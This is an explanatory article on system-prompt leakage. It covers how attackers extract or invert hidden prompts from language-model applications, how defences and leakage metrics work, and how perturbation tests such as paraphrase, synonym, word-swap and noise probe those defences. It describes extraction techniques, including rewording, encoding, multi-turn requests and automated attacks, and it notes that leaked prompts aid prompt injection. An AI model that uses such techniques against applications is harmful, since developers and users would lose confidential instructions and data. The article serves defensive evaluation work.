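# Testing defences against hidden-prompt leakage with paraphrase, synonym, word-swap and noise tests

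## Hidden prompts, how they leak and how they are protected

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it receives, called its prompt. A chatbot user's question is usually only the last part of that prompt. The application puts the developer's instructions before every question and doesn't show them to the user. A hidden prompt is text like this, which the model receives but people who can see its answers are not supposed to read.

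Attackers get hidden prompts by asking the model for the text or by working it out from the model's answers. Developers' defences range from telling the model in one line not to reveal the prompt to replacing the prompt with a string of numbers that no one can read.

### Who hides a prompt, and why

The most common hidden prompt is the system prompt, which a developer writes to set the model's role, its rules and the form of its answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the system prompt to the core program logic of traditional software, with the model as the engine that runs it. Editing the prompt is also a much quicker way to change a product than retraining the model. After the chatbot Grok produced antisemitic text in July 2025, its maker xAI deleted a line from the system prompt, according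 to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* ("System instructions"), a Greek news report from May 2026. The same report describes a hobbyist from Iceland who got the most popular chatbots to reveal their system prompts, which ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words.

Developers want to keep a system prompt secret mainly because it is all or much of the product. A competitor who has it can copy the application by pasting the prompt into another model. Some developers also fear that users who know the rules could get around them more easily.

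The other kind of hidden prompt belongs to a user. People put private and identifying details in their questions and want to keep them from third parties who may still see the answers. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of distributed inference, where several computers each run some of the model's layers and pass intermediate results to the next. The operator of the last computer sees the answer but never receives the question.

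Here is an invented system prompt of forty words, for the chat assistant of a garden shop:

> You are the advice assistant of a garden shop. Answer in three short sentences. Recommend plants from the spring catalogue first. Never suggest plants that are poisonous to cats. Offer a ten percent discount only if the customer asks twice.

Nothing in the prompt is dangerous, and most of it would not interest a thief, but the shop would rather its customers did not read the last sentence.

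### Extraction and inversion

Prompt extraction means using queries to get a model to reveal its hidden prompt. An attacker might ask the garden assistant to repeat its instructions. If it refuses, the attacker can reword the request, ask for the text in an encoded form, or spread the request over several harmless-looking turns. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also describes automated attacks. PLeak searches for effective queries on stand-in models, then uses them on the real target. LeakAgent trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for queries that work. Nayan and colleagues count verbatim, near-verbatim and semantically equivalent copies of the prompt as leaks, including those an attacker pieces together from several replies.

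Extraction overlaps with prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions, but the two have different goals. An extraction query can simply ask the model to repeat everything so far, without overriding any instructions, so detectors built for injection can miss it. When Yang and colleagues tested one such detector, DataSentinel, on a collection of extraction queries, it caught only 38.3% of them.

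In prompt inversion, the attacker reconstructs the hidden prompt without getting the model to repeat it, using either the model's ordinary outputs or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. Ye and colleagues treat the model as a random function *f* and draw an output *y* from *f*(*x*), where *x* is the hidden prompt. The attacker collects a set of outputs *Y* and trains an inverse model *f*⁻¹ so that its guess *f*⁻¹(*Y*) is as close as possible to *x*. An attacker targeting a system prompt can ask the application many questions and pool the answers, whereas one targeting a user's prompt may have only one output to work with.

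An attacker might ask the garden assistant a few dozen normal questions about hedges and window boxes. Every answer would have three sentences and put spring plants first, and none would mention lilies. An inverse model trained on thousands of prompts and their outputs could use these patterns to reconstruct something like the first four sentences of the prompt. It would probably miss the fifth, because the discount rule affects the answers only when somebody asks for a discount twice. Inversion can recover only what shows in the outputs the attacker collected, whereas a successful extraction reveals the discount rule as easily as the rest.

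Inversion also tends to recover a prompt's content in different words. Ye and colleagues tested earlier methods on 500 system prompts that the inverse models had not seen in training. Output2prompt, which works from text outputs alone, reproduced none of the prompts exactly, but its reconstructions scored about 91 out of 100 for similarity to the originals. A defender who counted only exact copies would have recorded no leaks. Ye and colleagues' own attack requires more access, because the attacker must have a copy of the target model's weights. They argue that this is realistic because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team publish the weights of models that they also offer as a web service.

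### Families of defence

Defensive instructions are the easiest measure to implement. The developer adds a sentence to the system prompt that forbids the model to disclose it, or limits the length of any passage the model may quote. A variant repeats the developer's instructions before and after the user's message. These defences work only if the model detects that the attacker is requesting its prompt and follows the prohibition despite the attacker's wording. They do not protect against inversion, because the attacker never asks for anything forbidden.

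Other developers leave the real instructions as they are and surround them with decoys and inserted text. They might put a fake prompt where the model will read it first, so that an attacker extracts that instead. For the garden assistant, the fake prompt could describe a superhero with orders to save the world. Rare or irrelevant words scattered around the true prompt, or a long meaningless prefix, are meant to disrupt attacks that rely on the prompt being ordinary text. A decoy works on an attacker who accepts the first plausible answer, but one who notices that the assistant talks only about hydrangeas will realise the prompt is fake and try again.

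A simple output filter blocks any answer that overlaps with the protected text. This stops attackers who need the text verbatim, but not those who can use a translation or summary. PromptKeeper, a more elaborate leak detector, computes the probability the model assigns to its own answer, compares it with the probabilities for normal answers, and has the model write a new answer if the difference is too large. It therefore relies on leaks being statistically unusual. Detectors can also screen incoming queries. AdvGuard, which Nayan and colleagues propose, links similar queries within a session into a graph and looks for patterns of repeated probing. Its threat model excludes attackers who spread their queries over several accounts.

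A more radical approach replaces the readable prompt with vectors. PromptObfuscation trains a soft prompt, a learned sequence of vectors placed in the model's input, to produce the same behaviour as the original system prompt. SysVec instead injects vectors into the model's middle layers. A related defence, AREA, keeps the text and adds a soft prompt after it. Removing the text protects the wording from attackers who have no access to the model's internals, because the model has no written instructions to recite. But if the replacement works, the garden assistant still recommends spring plants in three sentences, so its outputs provide as much evidence for inversion as before.

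Defenders can also add noise, by altering some words of each answer or making the model choose its words more randomly, so that the answers reveal less about the prompt. There is some reason to expect this to help. Ye and colleagues replaced and reordered words in the outputs of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and found that its ability to infer the prompt from the output shifted sharply. However, they were testing a hypothesis about how models work, and GPT-2 had not been trained for the task. Attackers can also prepare for noise. To build their attack on user prompts, the same researchers sampled four outputs for each prompt at a high randomness setting and trained the inverse model, which infers prompts from outputs, to treat them as equivalent. Noise is a good defence against attackers who expected clean answers, but the researchers conclude that prevalent defences offer limited protection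 overall.

### A measurement of 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues measured how well deployed applications resist prompt extraction. They chose 200 applications from each of six commercial platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. The selection included popular and less popular applications in a range of categories. An automated pipeline sent each application extraction queries that circulate openly in security communities, so the researchers needed no inside knowledge and designed no new attack.

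Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (88.7%) leaked their system prompts. The rate ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms, but Yang and colleagues do not disclose which platform had which rate.

Nobody outside the companies has the true prompts, so it is hard to know whether a model that recites its instructions is making them up. Where a developer had left contact details, Yang and colleagues asked the developer whether the text was genuine. For the rest, they sent each query ten times and treated the suspected prompt as a candidate if it came back with consistent meaning in at least seven replies. Two researchers then reviewed the logs separately, and the case counted as a leak only if both agreed.

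The rule is based on the idea that an invented prompt should vary between runs, while a real one should stay the same. That seems right for most invented prompts, but a decoy also comes back the same every time, so some of the 1,064 could in principle be successful defences that the study scored as failures. The rule can also miss real leaks. A query that extracts the prompt in three runs out of ten fails the test, even though an attacker needs only one success. It is hard to say which error is larger, but neither looks likely to bring a rate near 90% down to a reassuring level.

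About 52% of the leaking applications (some 550) already had defensive instructions in their system prompts. Yang and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. The figure shows that the instructions are often not enough, but not how much they help. That would require knowing how many of the 136 applications that did not leak also had them, and the method cannot reveal prompts that stayed hidden. The instructions would be doing some good if nearly all of those 136 applications had them, but probably none if only half did. Settling the question would require running the same application with and without the instructions.

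### The objection that prompts should hold no secrets

Many security engineers would say that protecting hidden prompts is misplaced effort. The best-known statement of this view is *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in the list of top risks for language-model applications maintained by OWASP, a software-security non-profit. It advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. They should keep passwords and access keys in systems the model cannot reach, and use ordinary code to control permissions. A leak then exposes nothing that matters. If a password does leak with the prompt, the mistake was putting it there, and disclosure of the prompt itself "does not present the real risk". The entry adds that attackers will work out many of the rules anyway just by using the application, which is a manual form of inversion.

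OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list on August 3, 2026, and renamed the entry LLM08:2026 Hidden Context Exposure, as the security company Invicti reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The new name covers everything the application gives the model that the user cannot see, including descriptions of the tools it can call and policy documents it has retrieved. The advice is, if anything, stricter than before, in that developers should assume "that hidden context is discoverable". But OWASP does not regard a leak as harmless. It describes exposure as amplifying other attacks and rates its severity from informational to critical.

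The objection is correct for credentials, which should be stored outside the prompt. In the sample of Yang and colleagues, 1.6% of the leaking applications exposed access secrets such as private keys. One was a popular travel planner whose system prompt contained a working key for a map service, which the developer cancelled after hearing of the leak. Developers' names, phone numbers and home addresses, which appeared in 2.9% of cases, should also have been kept out of the prompt.

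However, all the leaked prompts contained the application's functional logic, meaning its purpose and the rules it follows. This is harder to move out of the prompt. The garden shop could let its checkout software decide the discount instead, and OWASP would be right to recommend that. But the advice about which plants to recommend first has to stay in the prompt, because the model must read it to follow it. A developer whose prompt took months to write has a commercial interest in keeping it secret, even if it contains no password.

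Leaks also help with further attacks. Yang and colleagues cite a disclosed flaw in Windsurf, a coding agent, where an attacker could use the leaked prompt logic to abuse a poorly protected web-reading tool and steal configuration files. SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's guide to the 2026 entry, describes a milder case in which the attacker gains no credential but learns the names and parameters of the tools, and so knows which ones to target. A defender of the OWASP position can rightly answer that the tool was the problem in Windsurf too, and that proper protection would have kept it safe despite the leak. But applications have flaws their developers have not found yet, and keeping the prompt secret gives them some time to find them.

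The objection is weakest for users' prompts. A person who asks a model about an illness cannot move the sensitive part to a safer system, because the question itself is sensitive.

It makes sense to design an application as though its prompt will leak, and also to test how well a defence prevents leaks. Such tests are easy to get wrong. Suppose the garden shop installs a filter that blocks any answer containing a full sentence of its prompt, then tries fifty extraction queries and sees no leaks. This shows only that those fifty queries did not extract those five sentences. A differently worded query might still extract them. The assistant might also have told someone that persistent customers get a tenth off, which reveals the discount rule without repeating a sentence of the prompt. A different system prompt behind the same filter could fare worse, and the assistant's everyday answers may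 be as useful for inversion as before. As Nayan and colleagues say of their own results, less measured leakage does not establish confidentiality. A test would need to show that the defence protects the prompt in more than one wording.

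## What counts as a leak, and how it is scored

Testers use a leakage metric, a score for how much of the hidden prompt the attacker obtained, to decide which outputs count as leaks. The choice of metric can greatly change the result. In *PSM*, Jawad and Brunel (2025) sent polite requests for the system prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with no defence in place. The success rate was 0% when judged by shared wording and 54% when judged by shared meaning.

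The last sentence of the garden shop's prompt, eleven words long, is enough to show how the metrics differ:

> Offer a ten percent discount only if the customer asks twice.

Suppose an attacker collects three outputs:

- Copy: "Sure, here it is: Offer a ten percent discount only if the customer asks twice."
- Paraphrase: "Only customers who ask two times get a tenth off."
- Reversal: "Never offer a ten percent discount, even if the customer asks twice."

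The copy and the paraphrase both give the rule away. The reversal tells the attacker the opposite of the truth.

### Metrics that compare words

Here *s* is the hidden text, *r* is the output, and |*s*| and |*r*| are their lengths in words. Exact match is 1 if *r* = *s* and 0 otherwise. Even the copy scores 0, because four words come before it. Substring match is 1 if *s* appears anywhere in *r*, so the copy scores 1. Earlier work ignored punctuation, but *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) requires a true substring, so a copy with one comma changed scores 0.

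An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. N-gram overlap is the share of the hidden text's n-grams that also occur in the output. The discount rule has seven 5-grams. The copy contains all seven, and the reversal contains two ("offer a ten percent discount" and "if the customer asks twice").

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, works in the other direction. It takes the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the hidden text, *p*ₙ, for runs of one to four words, and combines them:

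BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

The factor *B* is 1 if the output is longer than the hidden text and e^(1 − |*s*|/|*r*|) otherwise, which penalises very short outputs. For the reversal, the four shares are 10/12, 8/11, 6/10 and 4/9, and BLEU is 0.63. The paraphrase shares no two-word run with the rule, so its BLEU is 0.

ROUGE-L recall uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

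ROUGE-L recall = LCS(*s*, *r*) / |*s*|

The reversal keeps ten of the rule's eleven words in order and scores 10/11, or 0.91. The paraphrase shares "only" and "a" with the rule, but in the opposite order, so just one of them counts and the score is 1/11.

Token F1 ignores word order. If the texts share *c* words, precision is *c*/|*r*|, recall is *c*/|*s*|, and F1 combines the two as 2*c*/(|*r*| + |*s*|).

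| Metric | Copy | Paraphrase | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Substring match | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap of five-word runs | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| BLEU | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Token F1 | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.87 |

Every metric in the table misses the paraphrase. The reversal scores high on the last three, and token F1 ranks it above the copy because the copy's polite opening lowers the score more than the reversal's change of meaning does.

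### Metrics that compare meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors *u* and *v* align:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ × ‖*v*‖)

A simplified embedding might have only two numbers, one for how much a text concerns plants and one for how much it concerns prices. The discount rule might get (1, 3), and the refusal "I can't discuss our discounts" might get (1, 2). Their cosine similarity is (1×1 + 3×2) / (√10 × √5), or 0.99, although the refusal reveals nothing about when the shop gives a discount. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, and they capture much more than topic. But topic still strongly affects them, so cosine similarity will usually detect the paraphrase and will often count the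 reversal as a match too.

Das and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the cosine similarity is at least 0.9, a threshold they took from earlier work in which most extractions exceeded it. They also observe that extra text around an extracted prompt lowers the similarity. The threshold is therefore suitable when the attacker wants a clean copy, but it can overstate how well a defence works, because an output that contains the whole prompt along with other text can score below 0.9.

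The remaining option is to have a language model compare the output with the hidden prompt and score it. Jawad and Brunel ask their judge for a 1 if the output contains a paraphrase of the prompt and a 0 if it does not fully preserve the meaning. Yang and colleagues ask for a rating from 1 to 10, so a perfect defence scores 1 rather than 0. A competent judge would score the copy and the paraphrase high and the reversal low.

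But a judge's rating depends on its instructions. Yang and colleagues' instructions describe a word-for-word copy as the best case and consistent meaning as the fallback. In their hardest test, the cosine similarity reached about 0.67 while the judge's rating stayed moderate. When they read the outputs, they found real leaks, mostly paraphrases and high-level restatements. The rating alone would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

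### A reversed prompt that outscores a faithful one

*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example of the reversal problem. The target is an instruction for an AI agent to look in the user's calendar, find upcoming meetings and summarise them. One candidate repeats the instruction almost word for word but has the agent refuse each of the three steps. The other keeps the meaning but rearranges the text into labelled fields, with the calendar as the source and a short overview of future appointments as the task.

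| Metric (out of 100) | Reversed meaning | Faithful restructuring |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.11 | 2.54 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.00 | 27.27 |
| BERTScore | 96.72 | 86.53 |

The ROUGE-L figure fits the F1 form of the metric, which takes precision into account. If "user's" counts as two words, the target has 22 words, the reversed text has 28, and they share 21 in the same order. F1 is then 2×21/(22 + 28), or 0.84, while recall alone would be 21/22, or 0.95. A tester who used ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 0.9 would record the reversed text as a successful extraction and the faithful text as a failure.

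BERTScore was meant to do better by comparing embeddings instead of spellings. It matches each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. But nearly every word of the target also appears in the reversed text, and a few added refusals barely lower the average, whereas the faithful version has near-synonyms instead and contains field labels that match nothing.

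BERTScore also gives good and bad extractions similar scores. In Li and colleagues' tests on MobileAgent, an agent that operates a phone, an extraction with none of the prompt's key terms scored 80.39. The best extraction, which had 77% of the key terms, scored 82.30.

The calendar example shows that these metrics can rank two texts in the wrong order, but it doesn't show how often this happens. A model that recites its prompt is unlikely to insert refusals, so clear reversals are probably rare in real attacks. Stock phrases inflate scores more often. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker gains points by recovering words such as "please" and "You are", which appear in many prompts and are worth nothing.

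### Key terms, behaviour and usefulness to an attacker

Li and colleagues propose three remedies. The first, structural keyword matching, has a language model read the true prompt and list its key terms, such as the system's role, specialist vocabulary, tools and their parameters, and constraints. The instructions exclude generic verbs and matters of style. The score is the share of the listed terms that appear in the extracted text.

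For the garden shop, the list might be "garden shop", "three sentences", "spring catalogue", "poisonous to cats" and "ten percent discount". An attacker then gets no credit for filler such as "You are the". The reversal still matches "ten percent discount" and the paraphrase still does not, because keyword matching ignores negation and misses synonyms unless the tester adds them to the list.

Another approach is to compare behaviour instead of wording. Li and colleagues run the same model once with the true prompt and once with the extracted one, put ten general questions to both versions, and measure how similar the answers are. For agents, they also check whether the actions agree. Attacks that had recovered almost nothing still produced agents whose text resembled the original's, but most of them failed completely on the actions. Li and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the underlying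 model, which can interpret the task with or without the right prompt.

Comparing behaviour also tests only the rules that the questions trigger. None of the ten questions includes a repeated request for a discount, so an extracted prompt without the discount rule could score as a perfect match. A tester who cares about that rule has to include a question that triggers it.

The third proposal, adversarial utility, is the gain in the success rate of some later attack when the attacker has the extracted prompt:

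Adversarial utility = success rate with the extracted prompt − success rate without it

How useful a leaked prompt is to an attacker comes closest to what a security team wants to know. Yang and colleagues concede that their two scores are proxies and do not measure this. In chatbot tests by Li and colleagues, a later prompt injection attack succeeded 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67% of the time with the best one.

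But the rate also rose to 40.67% with reconstructions that contained, on average, 0.34% of the key terms. Texts with so few key terms seem unlikely to have tripled the attack's success rate. More likely, Li and colleagues also worded the injection differently in the two conditions, so part of the gain may come from the wording. A cleaner control would keep the wording the same and paste in an unrelated prompt.

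### A strict test and a judge together

No single metric handles the copy, the paraphrase and the reversal reliably, so testers often combine two. Jawad and Brunel do this to evaluate PSM, a defence that adds a protective passage to the end of the system prompt. They use their yes-or-no judge together with an overlap test they call approximate match, which requires a ROUGE-L recall above 0.9. The overlap test takes little compute, gives the same result every time and rarely flags a harmless output as a leak, while the judge is there to catch paraphrases.

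The two tests often disagree. With the polite requests, undefended GPT-4.1-mini leaked in 26% of attempts by the overlap test and 78% by the judge. A higher rate from the judge is expected, because only the judge counts paraphrases. But in one test of a decoy prompt on the same model, the overlap test flagged 51% of attempts and the judge only 21%. So in at least 30% of attempts, the output contained more than nine tenths of the prompt's words in order, but the judge did not flag it. A likely reason is that many of these outputs contained the decoy as well as the real prompt, and the judge did not count the mixture as a paraphrase. It is safer to count an output as a leak if either test flags it.

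Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, labelled 200 outputs by hand to measure how many leaks exact matching misses. They found leaks in 100 of the outputs, and exact matching had caught 88 of these. The 12 it missed also revealed sensitive content, but the labellers graded them all as weaker leaks than the 88.

The outputs came from agents that leaked stored memories, retrieved documents and tool results, not system prompts. Attackers can often extract such records verbatim, which would reduce the number of missed leaks. The figures of 0% and 54% for GPT-5-mini suggest that the gap can be far wider for system prompts, although that comparison relies on a judge, whereas Huang and colleagues relied on people.

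Both of Jawad and Brunel's tests score the prompt as a whole, so they can miss a leak of one important sentence. If the garden assistant recites only the discount rule, ROUGE-L recall is 11/40, or 0.28, and the judge should answer 0 because the output does not preserve the full meaning of the prompt. Neither test registers a leak, even though the discount rule is the one sentence the shop wanted to protect. Scoring each sentence or rule separately solves this.

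### Refusals and lucky guesses

Metrics can also produce false positives. Yang and colleagues found this when testing AREA, their soft-prompt defence. On Llama-2 the judge's average rating was 1.57, close to the minimum, but the cosine similarity was 0.41. On Llama-3.1 the rating was about the same, 1.40, but the similarity was only 0.13. They read the outputs and found that Llama-2 tended to explain its refusals at length, while Llama-3.1 refused briefly. A garden assistant that answers "I'm sorry, I can't share my instructions, but I'd love to help you choose plants" hasn't leaked its prompt, yet it gets a higher similarity score than one that answers "No".

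Li and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a stock-control bot for a warehouse. One attack got the bot to return its usual report form with the fields empty and a note that it did not have the information. This response scored 82.91 for similarity to the true prompt, close to the 85.24 scored by an extraction that had recovered every key term. The empty form also contained 43% of the key terms, because the prompt specifies the form's field names. Anyone who asks the bot an ordinary question would see those names too.

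A raw score therefore means little until the tester knows what an attacker would score with no leak at all. Two baselines are easy to calculate for the garden shop's full forty-word prompt. One is an unrelated prompt, such as "You are a translator. Never add comments to the text." It has six words in common with the real prompt in the same order, so its ROUGE-L recall is 0.15. The other is a guess by somebody who knows only what the application is for:

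> You are a helpful assistant for a garden shop. Answer questions about plants. Recommend products from the shop. Never give advice that is dangerous.

This guess shares twelve words with the prompt, in the same order, and scores 0.30, while the output that recited the discount rule scored 0.28. A guess by somebody who has never used the assistant therefore scores higher than a leak of the prompt's most valuable sentence. If the tester compares each output with the discount rule alone, the real leak scores 1.00 and the guess scores 0.18, because the guess happens to contain "a" and "the".

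One way to use the baseline is to rescale the score, so that 0 means no better than a guess and 1 means complete recovery:

Adjusted score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The baseline also has to allow the same number of tries as the test. If the tester reports the attacker's best result from fifty outputs, the baseline should be the best of fifty guesses, because the best of many tries is usually higher than the average.

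In the agent tests by Li and colleagues, extracted texts with no key terms still had similarity scores between 53 and 74 out of 100. One of these texts, a vague description of an assistant that helps with a variety of tasks, scored 57 against a prompt about tapping and swiping on a phone screen.

Nayan and colleagues tested their AdvGuard defence against the automated attack PLeak on seven sets of prompts. Exact and substring match fell to between 0.00 and 0.02, but embedding similarity and ROUGE-L stayed between 0.08 and 0.33. Without a baseline for each set of prompts, we can't tell whether the higher scores reflect remaining leakage or are what any text on the same subject would score.

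Unrelated prompts and guesses do not account for matching text that comes from the user. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, point out that a judge who sees only the output cannot know where its content came from. A customer might write that a friend got ten percent off by asking twice, and the assistant might repeat this. The judge would count a leak, although the customer supplied the secret. Feng and Stiller solve this by excluding queries that already contain protected content. The tester could also show the judge the query.

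### Checking the judge

A language model acting as judge makes mistakes, so its verdicts need checking against human labels. Jawad and Brunel report no such check, which makes it hard to know how far to trust their 54%. Several studies of other kinds of leakage do report checks against human labels, and the results of those checks vary a good deal.

The simplest measure is the percentage of outputs on which the judge and the human agree, but it flatters a judge when leaks are rare. If 95 of 100 outputs are clean, a judge that always answers "no leak" agrees with the human 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

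κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater answers yes. The judge that always answers "no leak" gets a kappa of 0. *AgentCIScope* (2026), a study of privacy in AI agents, reports 92.0% agreement on 50 tasks and a kappa of 0.83. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from 81.2% to 96.8%, so the judge could be wrong on anywhere from about one task in thirty to one in five.

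Whether a judge tends to miss leaks or raise false alarms also matters. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants bring up stored memories where they do not belong, checked its judge on 52 samples. The judge found 85% of the real leaks (its recall), and 68% of the samples it flagged were real leaks (its precision). The only whole numbers that fit these percentages are 17 of 20 leaks found and 8 false alarms among the 32 clean samples. A judge with that false-alarm rate would report 25% leakage for a defence that never leaked.

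*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests whether models still disclose facts they were supposed to forget. Its judge erred in the opposite direction. It agreed well with a human on full disclosures (kappa 0.86), but when partial disclosures also counted, its leak rate was 11.4 percentage points below the human's.

Judges and people disagree most about partial leaks. *PrivacyBench* (2025) counted only complete and explicit disclosures as leaks, and its judge agreed with a human reviewer on 93 of 100 conversations. Some of the mismatches were partial disclosures that the judge flagged. Whether these are errors depends on the rule. A shop that would mind a customer learning that "there may be something for people who persist" needs a stricter rule than *PrivacyBench* used, and it has to give that rule to both the judge and the human reviewer.

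*Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of confidential information passed between AI agents, has the most careful procedure of the five. It combines a detector for listed phrases and their known aliases with a judge for paraphrases and inferences. Two of the researchers labelled outputs without knowing which condition each came from. They used some of those labels to set the judge's threshold, then froze it before looking at the later experiments so that they could not adjust it to make a defence look better. In one of those experiments, the judge found 97.8% of the leaks from one model and 94.9% from another, with precision above 97%.

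The human labels should cover outputs from the test itself, both with and without the defence, because a judge may do well on an undefended model's long recitations but badly on a defended model's hedged refusals. If its error rate differs between the two, the comparison is biased even when overall agreement is high. Random samples from a defended application will contain few leaks, so the tester should add some difficult cases: a paraphrase of a single rule, a translation, a reversal, a chatty refusal and a guess by somebody who has never seen the prompt.

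## Paraphrase, synonym replacement, word swaps and noise defined

A perturbation is a controlled change that a tester makes to a text to see whether a result still holds. For example, the tester might change "customer" to "client" in the garden shop's discount rule before running a filter on it.

Several of the standard procedures come from another field. Wei and Zou (2019), in *EDA*, edited training sentences at random to give small text classifiers more examples to learn from. They needed each edited sentence to keep only its label, such as "positive review". A leak test needs more than that, because a review can lose most of its detail and still be positive, whereas the discount rule becomes a different rule if "twice" changes. Their formula for the number of edits is still useful:

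*n* = *αl*

Here *l* is the length of the text in words and *α* is the rate the tester sets. For the eleven-word discount rule, a rate of 10% gives 1.1 edits, which rounds to one, and 30% gives 3.3, which rounds to three.

### Replacing single words

Synonym replacement from a dictionary has three steps:

1. Set aside the stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "if".
2. Pick *n* of the remaining words at random.
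3. Look each one up in a dictionary of synonyms, usually the English database WordNet, and put in one of its synonyms at random.

Most errors in synonym replacement come from the look-up, because WordNet groups synonyms by sense and many words have several senses. In Wei and Zou's example, "the back roads of life" became "the backward road of life". Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined PWWS, an attack on text classifiers that takes its replacements from WordNet. Of some 26,600 replacements, 20.2% matched the sense of the original word. Another 75.4% were synonyms of a different sense, as when "recommend" in a film review becomes "urge". PWWS is designed to pick words that mislead a classifier, so random picks from the same dictionary might match the original sense more often.

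*Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) describes a more careful version of synonym replacement. It uses only the dictionary's first sense, drops rare and multiword candidates, and matches the new word to the tense or number of the old one. Even so, it turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?"

The other source of replacements is a masked language model, such as BERT, which is trained to fill gaps in sentences. The tester hides a word and replaces it with one of the model's top predictions. The prediction usually fits the sentence but may be unrelated to the hidden word. Among BERT's top thirty predictions, Chiang and Lee found an average of 0.08 synonyms that matched the hidden word's sense in the sentence and 0.06 antonyms. They counted only synonyms listed in WordNet, which slightly understates the number of synonyms because WordNet does not list "great" under "good", for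 example.

Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2025), in *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution*, improve the model's guesses for the missing word by giving it the original sentence along with the one containing the gap. They then use WordNet to remove unsuitable guesses, such as antonyms.

### Moving words and adding noise

For a random swap, the tester picks two words at random, exchanges them, and repeats this *n* times. The text keeps all its words, so the swaps do not change token F1.

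Most swaps produce a scrambled sentence, but some produce a fluent one with a different meaning. Swapping "plants" and "cats" in the shop's fourth sentence gives "Never suggest cats that are poisonous to plants." *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced 108,463 pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but only some of the pairs are paraphrases. One pair has flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York. Leading models of the time judged fewer than 40% of the pairs correctly when trained on older data, and 85% after training on the new pairs.

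Random word noise replaces *n* randomly chosen words with unrelated ones. Ye and colleagues draw the replacements from WordNet. Harel-Canada and Sahai (2026), in *SLAM*, use words of nearly the same length from the other texts in the test. For noise that still reads smoothly, a tester can use a masked language model to suggest replacements. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) removes synonyms and antonyms from BERT's predictions and picks a random word from the rest.

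Character noise changes spelling. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, insert symbols such as "#" into words to imitate typing errors or deliberate disguise. People can still read the text, but an exact-match check misses it. Testers should state whether their noise rate counts words or characters. The discount rule has eleven words and fifty letters, so adding one symbol to each of three words gives a rate of 27% by words and 6% by characters.

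### Rewriting whole sentences

A tester can paraphrase a passage by asking a model for several rewrites that keep the meaning, then discarding the bad ones. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) prompts a model for five versions of each question, with an instruction to avoid negations. Back-translation paraphrases a passage by translating it into another language, such as French, and then back into English.

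Both methods change wording and order together, and neither has a natural rate. DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, does have settings for how much to change vocabulary and order. With a general-purpose model, the tester would have to generate many versions and select those with about the right number of changes. The table shows versions of the discount rule chosen this way, and all the examples are invented.

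| Perturbation | What it mainly changes | Set to 10% | Set to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from a dictionary | Wording | Offer a ten percent discount only if the client asks twice. | Offer a ten percent deduction only if the client inquires twice. |
| Words from a masked model | Wording, often content | Offer a ten percent discount only if the customer pays twice. | Offer a ten percent refund only if the customer pays online. |
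| Random swap | Order | Offer a ten percent customer only if the discount asks twice. | If a twice percent customer only offer the discount asks ten. |
| Random word noise | Content | Offer a ten percent discount only if the glacier asks twice. | Offer a ten violin discount only if the glacier asks marble. |
| Character noise | Spelling | Offer a ten percent disc#ount only if the customer asks twice. | Offer a t@en percent disc#ount only if the customer asks twi!ce. |
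| Paraphrase by a model | Wording and order | Offer a ten percent discount only when the customer asks twice. | Give a ten percent discount only when the shopper asks twice. |
| Back-translation | Wording and order | Offer a ten percent reduction only if the customer asks twice. | Offer a reduction of ten percent only if the customer asks twice. |

At such low rates, a paraphrase hardly differs from synonym replacement. Without a limit, the model could reword the text as heavily as in the earlier example, "Only customers who ask two times get a tenth off".

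### The rate set and the rate reached

The rate that a tester sets is often not the rate at which the text changes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, measure the latter, the effective perturbation rate, by comparing the two texts position by position:

*ρ* = (number of positions where *w*ᵢ ≠ *w*ᵢ′) / *L*

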